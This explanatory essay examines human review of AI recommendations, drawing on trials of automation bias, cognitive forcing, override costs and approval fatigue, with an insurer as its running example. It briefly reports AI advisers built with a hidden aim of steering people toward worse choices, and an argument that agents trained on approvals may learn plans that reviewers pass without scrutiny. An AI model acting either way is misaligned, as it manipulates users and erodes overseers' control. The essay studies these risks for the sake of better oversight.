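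Older research also suggests that expertise may not protect people from outside influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience read listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. The same article describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six is a very small sample, but skilled readers do have more to lose because their unaided judgments are better.

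Expertise may help more when there is a mistake to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring assessment while thinking aloud. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, so they completed less of the task. Checking code can show an expert that it is invalid, but it can't reveal an error in the choice between yield per hectare and yield per operating cost, because neither measure is wrong.

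Careful preparation doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. One analyst in the Anthropic trial spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and wrote a detailed plan before using the agent. When the agent recommended different choices on two of the decisions, he replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation." He may have found the arguments convincing, or he may have wanted to finish, but in either case those two choices were not independent of the agent.

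The insurer also can't find out whether a decision was a handler's own by asking the handler. In the trial, 52% of analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Confidence averaged 71 out of 100 among analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions and 73 among those who departed from it at least once.

Finding the AI helpful is weak evidence that its advice was good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective of steering people towards a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these two shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 86.8% of participants called one of them helpful and 78.9% the other.

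### Deference when neither option is wrong

These results don't show that the analysts in the Anthropic trial were wrong. Overreliance can only be judged against a correct answer, and Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions that had none. An analyst with no strong view who took a well-argued suggestion may have acted sensibly, since flipping a coin would have been no better.

The deference still mattered, because each choice could move the estimated productivity gain by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. The board had asked for a professional's judgment, but the recommendation it received under a professional's name depended largely on a few effectively random choices. KIberblick reports that the researchers are concerned that organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgment.

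The insurer faces the same problem with the claim for the pipe that dripped for nine days, where competent handlers disagree about whether the damage was "gradual". Suppose it receives 100 such claims a month and handlers working alone would refuse half of them. If they depended on the AI as much as the analysts did, they would refuse 86 when it recommended refusal and 14 when it recommended payment. A model update that reversed the recommendation could then change the outcome for 72 customers a month, even though nobody at the insurer had reconsidered the clause. Reviewers checking for errors would find none, because each decision would be defensible.

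The insurer could measure this dependence by randomly assigning which side the AI takes on closed claims, where no customer's money is at stake. It would not need to know the correct decision on any claim. The dependence matters more when many organisations use the same model, because the model's preferences could make experts seem to agree independently. The researchers who ran the trial also warn of this.

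### The heart-sound trial

When there is a right answer, an experiment can also test whether people return to their own judgment as an AI gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students and another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision.

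The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also took the picture of the heart sound from a different recording, as another clue that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others gave their own classification first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes reviewers think before they can rely on the AI.

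Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, people did worse than the AI. In the other three, their final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided answers half of them had just recorded. The accuracy of those unaided answers did not fall significantly during the trial. The AI's errors therefore led people to give up right answers they had already entered, a clear sign of automation bias.

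Answering first did not help. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there was the same as the catch rate. People who answered first got 52% right, while people who saw the recommendation first got 65%. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. The two groups changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block is only about one recording in ten and, judging by the spread of scores, could be due to chance. So the trial is decent evidence against a large benefit from answering first, but weak evidence of harm.

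Only six of the 48 people (12.5%) reported the decline without a prompt, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% in the last block by doing the opposite of its recommendations.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves as well as the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell, although the accuracy of those answers did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to question their own judgment rather than the system.

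The trial compressed a decline that might take months in a hospital into 40 recordings, and the AI's reliability always fell in the same order. The mismatched pictures may have confused people in the last block regardless of the AI's advice. Participants also had no patient to examine, and nearly half reported no professional experience. Still, an insurer shouldn't count on individual handlers to notice that its AI has deteriorated. Someone who sees all the handlers' results together has a much better chance of noticing.

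### Other evidence on resisting wrong advice

Earlier evidence for cognitive forcing was more encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary displays of an AI's recommendation and explanation, in an experiment with 199 people. One design had people answer before seeing the recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Overall, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance relative to the ordinary displays. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

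The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Buçinca and colleagues' main result combines three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering first, and they did not test an AI that broke down during the task. The heart-sound trial does isolate that effect, but it had only 24 people in each group. An insurer that wants to use cognitive forcing should test it on its own handlers before assuming it works.

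Wrong advice from a language model can impair the diagnostic reasoning of even doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

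Errors from another source, such as a textbook with three misprinted pages, might have lowered scores just as much, but the trial didn't test this. It also had no group without advice and no group without training, so it can't show that the physicians would have done better alone or that the training was useless. It does show that the physicians often failed to filter out the errors, which matters to a hospital whether or not the problem is specific to AI.

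However, the physicians resisted many of the errors. The group with altered advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the physicians given altered advice still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, or about 54% using the larger, adjusted difference.

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained three deliberate errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating came from three language models of different families. Physicians with these nudges scored 7.6 percentage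 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain, but independent judgment may explain little of it. The lights marked which recommendations were suspect, so some physicians may have relied less on ChatGPT only by relying more on three other models. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which helped. And other models may catch errors that researchers insert on purpose but miss those that language models tend to share.

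The most hopeful evidence comes from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, which the researchers could later compare with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

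The resistance was only partial, and the wrong scores were not randomly assigned. But the hotline staff were trained, were making real decisions, and had information that the score did not use, including what the caller had said. The people in the heart-sound trial also had their own evidence, but few had comparable practice. The insurer's handlers are more like the hotline staff if they regularly settle claims unaided and can speak to customers. If they spend all day confirming the AI's recommendations from a summary it wrote, they have much less basis for disagreeing with it.

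### Four ways to protect a reviewer's judgment

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering first | A record of the reviewer's unaided view | The final answer, which the reviewer can still change | A full reading before any help from the AI |
| Delayed advice | Time to think before the recommendation appears | Reviewers who wait without thinking | Delay and irritation |
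| Arguments for both sides | Awareness that there is a choice | Right answers, if the opposing argument is persuasive | More reading and more false overrides |
| A second blind reviewer | An answer that the recommendation cannot have influenced | The decision when the two reviewers disagree | A second reading, and someone to settle disagreements |

Answering first is most useful if the organisation keeps the first answer and uses it. Suppose each of the 1,500 claims on which the insurer's AI is least certain has only two possible decisions. The AI is wrong on 380 of them. Handlers who are right on 90% of claims when they work alone, whether or not the AI is right, would get 1,350 right. After seeing the recommendations, with the usual catch rate of 60% and false override rate of 5%, they would get 1,292 right.

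If handlers only switch towards the AI, they change 170 of their answers, 56 for the better and 114 for the worse. The insurer could send those 170 claims, two thirds of which would contain an error, to a colleague. Without the first answers, it couldn't distinguish them from other claims on which the handler accepted the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues add that answering first may help people keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer. Handlers in a hurry may enter the first answer that comes to mind, which would make the record much less useful.

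Delayed advice is easier to introduce, but it leaves no record of what the handler thought. A 30-second delay on each of the 1,500 claims would add up to 12.5 hours a month. An agent can also hold back its advice until it has asked the user for a view, a suggestion from the Anthropic trial. The agent's influence was somewhat smaller on analysts who had already stated a preference, at 53 percentage points compared with 72. However, those analysts had volunteered their preferences, so they may have had stronger views to begin with.

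Arguments for both sides suit decisions with no single right answer. The agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and many analysts didn't ask. Turner suggests a standing instruction telling the agent to point out each such choice and explain why the analyst might choose differently. This takes little effort to set up, but reading the arguments takes time, as does reading displays of an agent's alternatives. The trial did not test whether the instruction works.

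The same design could backfire on claims that do have a right answer, because whenever the AI is right, the best case for the other side is an argument for the wrong answer. The insurer might therefore ask for both arguments on the dripping pipe claim, but not on a routine windscreen claim.

A second blind reviewer protects best, since a recommendation can't sway someone who hasn't seen it. The insurer also has to keep the AI's highlights and summaries out of the file. Blind review also provides data for measuring errors. A second reviewer who sees the recommendation protects less, because an argument that persuaded the first handler may persuade the second.

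After the first handler has decided the 1,500 claims, 208 decisions are wrong. If a colleague reviewed every claim blind, got 90% right, and made mistakes unrelated to the first handler's, they would disagree with 187 of the wrong decisions and 129 of the right ones. Someone would then have to settle 316 disagreements. At €10 for each reading and each settlement, this would cost €18,160. Checking only the 170 switched answers would cost €1,700 and find 114 errors, if the first review's €10 already pays for a full reading.

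If the person who settles the disagreements is always right, blind review fixes 73 more errors for an extra €16,460, or about €225 each. When a wrong decision costs €200, checking the switched answers is slightly better value. Refusals after a house fire, where a mistake costs far more than €225, should get a blind second reading.

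## What it costs a reviewer to disagree

The fifth condition is that reviewers say so when they disagree. If a handler thinks a payout of €900 looks high for a damaged floor, the insurer learns of her doubt only if she records it. Several things can stop her. Rejecting a recommendation often takes more clicks and typing than accepting it, and she may also have to justify the rejection in writing. She may have a quota of claims to finish that day. If she overrides the AI and is wrong, she takes the blame alone, whereas if she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can share the blame with the AI. She may also believe that speaking up will change nothing.

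### A model of the effort

Suppose the handler values catching an error as much as *V* minutes of her own work, and rejecting takes *c* minutes longer than accepting. If she thinks the chance of error is *p*, rejecting is worth her while when *p* × *V* is more than *c*, or

*p* > *c* / *V*

If a reviewer thinks catching an error is worth ten minutes of her time, and rejecting an output takes four minutes longer than accepting it, she rejects only when she thinks the chance of error is above 40%. If rejecting takes only one minute longer, her threshold is 10%.

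If being blamed for a wrong override would be as bad for her as losing *B* minutes, the threshold becomes (*c* + *B*) / (*V* + *B*). The table starts with the handler whose threshold is 10% and adds one burden at a time.

| Added cost | Change in the model | New threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A longer form | *c* rises from 1 to 4 | 40% |
| A justification that takes two minutes to write | *c* rises from 1 to 3 | 30% |
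| A quota that makes each extra minute feel like two | *c* rises from 1 to 2 | 20% |
| Blame equivalent to five minutes | *B* rises from 0 to 5 | 40% |
| A belief that the insurer ignores half of all rejections | *V* falls from 10 to 5 | 20% |

With the justification, the quota and the belief combined, she loses six minutes by rejecting a recommendation and gains five, so she would accept one she knew was wrong.

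The insurer would set a much lower threshold. On the earlier figures, a five-minute review costs €10 and a wrong decision costs €200, so catching an error is worth 100 minutes of a handler's time. Suppose each rejection takes four extra minutes of the handler's time and five minutes of a colleague's, and the colleague always decides correctly. The insurer then gains whenever a handler reports a doubt above 9%, but a handler with a threshold of 40% won't report most of those doubts.

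Handlers can reject recommendations more readily when a rejection only records a doubt than when it changes the decision. If a claim has only two possible decisions, reversing the recommendation helps only when it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose handlers have doubts about 400 claims a month, in four groups of 100 with error rates of 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The recommendations on these claims contain 180 errors. If handlers reject recommendations with an error rate above 40%, they reject 200, of which 130 are wrong. If they lower the threshold to 10%, they reject all 400, which adds 50 wrong recommendations and 150 right ones. The lower threshold does more harm than good if each rejection reverses the decision. If each rejection sends the claim to a colleague instead, the extra 200 reviews cost €2,000 and can save €10,000.

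The model leaves out the time that checking takes. A handler who expects 8% of recommendations to be wrong, and thinks catching an error is worth ten minutes, has reason to spend at most 48 seconds checking a claim, even if a check always finds the error. The model also assumes that she already doubts the recommendation, which anchoring can prevent, and that she judges the chance of error well. People also consider more than time. The child-maltreatment hotline staff described earlier overrode many wrong risk scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do it.

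### When rejecting means supplying the right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort in a randomised experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves and scored the workers' responses against experts' answers.

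The study varied three things at random. Some participants who marked a figure as incorrect had to enter the right one, while others did not. Each participant's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong suggestions.

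People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The paper's abstract describes the effect as reduced engagement, but a higher threshold for rejecting suggestions explains it just as well.

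For the insurer, such a shift could even improve decisions. If the crowdworkers' accuracy did not fall across four wrong suggestions and three right ones, their false override rate must have dropped by at least a third more points than their catch rate did. If the insurer's catch rate fell by three points and its false override rate by four, handlers would miss 24 more errors but override 368 fewer right recommendations. They override only 5% of right recommendations, though, so a four-point drop is unlikely. The crowdworkers had much more room to improve. On one right suggestion that required specialist knowledge of emissions rules, only 21% of them gave the right answer.

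If reviewers must supply the right answer whenever they override a suggestion, the insurer gets a correction with each override but learns of fewer errors. Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that one group judges the suggestions and another corrects those the first group flags. A person judging a claim would then have the same amount of work whether she accepted or rejected the suggestion.

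Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a significant effect. People's attitudes mattered more, since those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. Making rejection easier also doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't doubt the output. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

The experiment was short, and typing a number takes little effort. The effect might be larger after several hours of work, or when a correction means rewriting a letter. Survey researchers have found in many studies that respondents similarly avoid answers that bring follow-up questions.

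### How correcting an AI affects trust in it

Correcting errors may also change how reviewers see the system. The 2020 paper *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* reported that giving feedback could lower people's trust in a system and their estimates of its accuracy, even when the system improved afterwards. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended that work with three experiments.

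In the first study, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. The system was right on 80% of the photographs in every round. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also had to fix the boxes. Some were told that the system was learning from their feedback, although it never changed.

The results of this experiment are weaker than the abstract's claim that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050) and is reported as not significant. But people who fixed the boxes were significantly more likely to think the system had got worse. The researchers also reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups, so this is not an independent replication.

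The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants could edit the words the system listed to explain its answers. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a plain mistake draws attention to the system's faults, while choosing relevant words feels more like teaching it one's own point of view. But the text system also explained its answers, and the researchers did not vary the task's subjectivity separately.

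The accuracy of all three systems stayed constant, but participants on average thought the face system got worse and the text system got better. The insurer should therefore measure the AI's accuracy where it can, rather than ask handlers whether the AI is improving.

Telling people that the face system was learning made no significant difference. But Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more frustrated when they saw no effect from their feedback than when they couldn't give any. An insurer that asks handlers for corrections should tell them what it did with those corrections.

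### Medication alerts, where overriding is easy

Prescribing software in hospitals has the opposite problem. It warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses after they have chosen a drug. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes "soft stops", which usually require the doctor only to acknowledge the warning before going ahead. Heeding the warning can mean choosing another drug, so overriding it is often easier.

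*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors examined patients' charts to decide whether the overrides were appropriate. Overall, the review found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, but the figure was as low as 0% for individual types of alert.

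The average covers large differences between types of alert. The table uses figures from an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes. The last column combines the first two.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
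| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference.

High override rates often reflect poor alerts. In the study with the highest rate, 96.2%, reviewers judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. More targeted alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of painkiller alerts based on patients'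 genes.

However, in one intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Hospitals have also tried making overrides harder. In a trial that Penn Medicine describes, a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing two drugs together led doctors to drop the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had their treatment delayed, though none came to harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hospital where doctors had to phone the laboratory if they wanted to repeat a test, and they overrode only 3% of alerts. We can't tell from that figure whether the other 97% of alerts were right or the doctors didn't want to make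 a phone call.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

An AI agent that asks permission for each step can make approval as automatic as dismissing an alert. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. If developers then train the agent on these approvals as signs of success, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought.

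Approval fatigue is the best supported part of this argument. Developers report it, and research on alerts also supports it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a growing share of irrelevant alerts. The galaxy experiment described earlier found no fall in accuracy over 150 images, so repetition alone doesn't always make people less accurate.

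People may also approve quickly without being tired. If one request in 100 is harmful and catching it is worth ten minutes of a reviewer's time, then under the effort model she has reason to spend at most six seconds on each request. A break won't raise that limit, but asking her about fewer, riskier actions will.

The evidence on loss of skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation, critical thinking and learning, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study did not test whether people became worse at reviewing an agent's work. To test this directly, researchers would have to spend months tracking how many errors people catch when they oversee agents. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

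*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how reviewer fatigue affects how many approvals an agent should request. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, three of them harmful, and a filter selects 30 for review, including two of the harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions when asked 30 times would stop 1.8 on average. If she caught only 50% when asked 300 times, she would stop 1.5. Asking about all 300 would stop more harmful actions only if her catch rate stayed above 60%. The paper's own results come from a model rather than experiments with people, so a company would need to measure how quickly its reviewers' catch rate falls.

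Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents take routine actions without approval, grouping related actions for review, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper does not test them together.

### Designs for recording disagreement

The simplest improvement is to make accepting and rejecting take equal effort. It would be better for the insurer to make rejection a single click and leave the rewriting to someone else, as Beck and colleagues suggest, than to make acceptance slower. Three extra minutes on each of 10,000 claims would take 500 hours a month.

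*Partial edits* let a handler change €900 to €700 without rejecting the whole recommendation. The edit records the correction, so she doesn't have to describe it separately. Partial edits help most with long drafts and grouped agent actions, where one small mistake might otherwise force her to choose between approving everything and starting again. But an edit may reflect a style preference, so the insurer can't count every edit as an AI error.

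*Reason codes*, short menus of explanations such as "misread invoice" or "wrong deductible", are quick to use, but people may choose whichever option closes the window. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors chose "other" for 19.7% of 496 overrides and wrote an explanation for only 3.6%. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which states a plan but doesn't show that anyone did the monitoring. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no recorded reason for 37.7% of alerts at two Saudi hospitals.

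Optional text is still useful, because a few comments can reveal a fault that affects everyone. *Cranky comments* describes how researchers used doctors' override comments to find malfunctions in 26% of a health system's active alert rules. According to Healthcare IT News, the idea came from a student who happened to notice such comments while reviewing overrides. Doctors had been reporting the faults in a box that apparently nobody read regularly. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues add in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that other users often can't see override reasons, even when a reason passes responsibility to one of them.

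Requiring a justification can be useful when the aim is to discourage overrides. In a trial summarised in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic against guidelines had to justify it, and inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points. A smaller pilot had found no significant effect. According to *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, colleagues in the pilot could see the justification in the patient's record, and a doctor who left it blank got a note saying none was given. An insurer that wants to hear about its AI's mistakes should avoid putting that kind of pressure on handlers.

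An "unsure" option lets a handler record a doubt without saying the AI is wrong. The closest example in these hospital studies is a blood pressure alert with a "remind me next visit" button. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors used the button for 14.6% of alerts and overrode 59.6%. Postponing is not quite the same as being unsure, and it may only delay the work. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert saved no time, partly because the alert came back. A claim marked "unsure" should therefore go to someone else, with a limit on how many that person can receive.

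*Escalation* sends the claim to a more senior colleague, who takes over responsibility for the decision. Handlers may escalate claims they could settle themselves if it takes only one click, but they may keep quiet if it takes a phone call, as the doctors who had to ring the laboratory may have done. The insurer can make escalation easy and give handlers feedback on claims they didn't need to escalate.

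*Protection from blame* means judging an override by what the handler could have known from the file, even if the override later proves wrong. Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to override the AI. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an inexperienced clinician who overrides a sound treatment recommendation and refers the patient to a specialist to avoid the risk. The insurer should therefore also protect handlers who reasonably accept a recommendation that proves wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that data on reviewers' behaviour can end up in performance evaluations. Handlers who expect this will have little reason to trust a promise of protection.

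The insurer still has to decide how much explanation to ask for. For the same 400 doubtful claims, suppose a full explanation adds three minutes to a one-minute rejection. If the insurer requires one for every rejection, handlers record 200 doubts, covering 130 errors, and spend ten hours explaining them. If it requires none, they record all 400 doubts, covering 180 errors, but the insurer doesn't learn why the handlers disagreed.

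As a compromise, the insurer could ask for an explanation after one in five rejections, chosen at random. The expected extra effort is then 1.6 minutes, so the threshold is 16% and handlers still record all 400 doubts. The insurer gets about 80 explanations, covering about 36 errors, for four hours of work. That is fewer than if it required one every time, but they include the 20% and 30% doubts that handlers would otherwise not record.

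## What a correction says about the model, and how to learn from it

The sixth condition is that a correction shows what was wrong. When a handler changes a payout from €900 to €700, the AI may have made a mistake, the handler may have made one, or the customer may have told her something that isn't in the file. The insurer should respond differently in each case, and if the handler made the mistake, the insurer shouldn't change the AI.

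### How much one override proves

An override is evidence of an error, and its strength depends on the reviewer. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of claims, and the reviewer has a catch rate of *c* and a false override rate of *f*, then

P(AI is wrong | override) = *e* × *c* / (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

For the insurer, *e* is 8%. The table compares three groups of reviewers.

| Catch rate | False override rate | Chance that an override marks a real error | Chance that an accepted recommendation is wrong |
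| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2% | 72% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 5% | 51% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 7.2% |

The middle row describes the insurer's handlers, who override 480 wrong recommendations and 460 right ones a month, so only about half of their overrides catch an error. If they overrode only 2% of right recommendations, an override would be fairly good evidence of an error. In the last row, most overrides reject right recommendations, but an override still raises the chance that the recommendation was wrong from 8% to 15%.

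The calculation is simpler in odds. Before review, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are 800 to 9,200, or 1 to 11.5. An override multiplies these odds by *c* / *f*, which is 12 for the insurer's handlers, so they become 12 to 11.5. The earlier break-even ratio of 11.5 comes from the same calculation, since overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of them mark real errors.

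An acceptance multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*), which depends mostly on the catch rate. If a reserved handler overrides 10% of wrong recommendations and 0.2% of right ones, her overrides are strong evidence, because 81% of them mark real errors. Her acceptances are almost no evidence, since 7.3% of the recommendations she accepts are wrong, compared with 8% before she looked, and the insurer would be wrong to count them as confirmed right answers.

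An override is also stronger evidence of an error on some claims than on others. If the handlers' rates were the same on all claims, an override would mark a real error 80% of the time when the AI's stated confidence is 80%, but only 20% of the time when it is 99%. An insurer that wants to learn about confident errors therefore needs to check the overrides in the 99% group before acting on them.

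How strong the evidence has to be depends on how the insurer uses it. An engineer who reads 20 of the handlers' overrides will find about ten real errors, which makes the review worthwhile. But if the insurer trains the model on all 940 overrides as errors, 460 of them will be wrongly labeled. Even an override that marks a real error can contain a wrong correction. If the right payout was €650, a handler who changed €900 to €700 was right to reject the original figure, but training on €700 would still teach the model the wrong amount.

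### Five reasons to override

Singh and colleagues propose a way to learn from overrides of medical AI. They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, in which people compare two outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also made a comparison, and her choice affects a real patient. But her reasons may have nothing to do with the quality of the recommendation, so the framework sorts overrides into five types. The examples here are from insurance.

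| Type | Example | What to update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context: the reviewer knows something the system doesn't | The customer said on the phone that the leak began in March | The information the system receives |
| Judgment: the reviewer has the same facts but disagrees | The handler doesn't think nine days of dripping is "gradual" | The model's view of which decision is better |
| Workflow: the reviewer agrees but can't act on it now | No surveyor is free this week | Nothing |
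| Protocol: a rule of the organisation takes precedence | A manager must approve payments above €5,000 | The system's description of the rules |
| Capability: the reviewer lacks the skill or confidence to follow the recommendation | A new handler passes a battery fire to a specialist instead of settling it | The estimate of the reviewer's skill, and perhaps the help she gets |

An insurer could use this table without any machine learning. If half of the overrides on water claims are based on what customers said on the phone, retraining the model on the final decisions won't help much, because its input still won't include that information. Adding call notes to the file might help.

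For training, Singh and colleagues adapt the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that someone prefers one option to another. Here *r* is the recommendation, *a* is what the reviewer did instead, and *R* is the value of an action, given the case and the organisation's circumstances:

P(reviewer prefers *a* to *r*) = σ( β(κ) × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)] )

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁ × κ

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The reviewer's skill at this kind of case, κ, runs from 0 to 1. If the alternative is better by one unit, a novice with a β of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time, and an expert with a β of 3 would choose it 95% of the time. The expert's choice is therefore evidence at odds of about 20 to 1, and the novice's at 1.6 to 1. This is the same idea as the ratio *c* / *f*, with the reviewer's skill determining how strong the evidence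 is.

Singh and colleagues consider a modification the most informative response. When a handler changes the AI's figure from €900 to €700, the change shows that she prefers the lower figure, that the AI was roughly right, and that it should adjust downward, whereas a rejection alone shows only that she wanted something else.

### How good advice can disappear

The main danger the framework addresses is what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians, like the inexperienced one described earlier, refer patients to a specialist instead of starting a heart failure drug that the AI rightly recommends. A system that gives every clinician's decision equal weight learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug. Patients then lose the advice in the places where clinicians needed help to follow it.

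Giving skilled clinicians more weight can prevent this, but only if the difference in weight is large enough. The 15 who follow the recommendation outweigh the 35 who don't only if each of the 15 counts for more than 2.3 times as much. With a smaller difference, the good advice still disappears, but more slowly. The example can't show which weights would be right in a real clinic.

The framework also has to estimate each clinician's skill, which it does from the same decisions by alternating between two steps. It first holds the values *R* fixed and rates a clinician as skilled if those values predict her choices. It then holds skill fixed and recalculates the values, giving skilled clinicians more weight. The paper acknowledges that this is circular. Clinicians who share a bad habit can look skilled because they agree with values that the system learned from them, and a lone clinician who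 is right would look incompetent.

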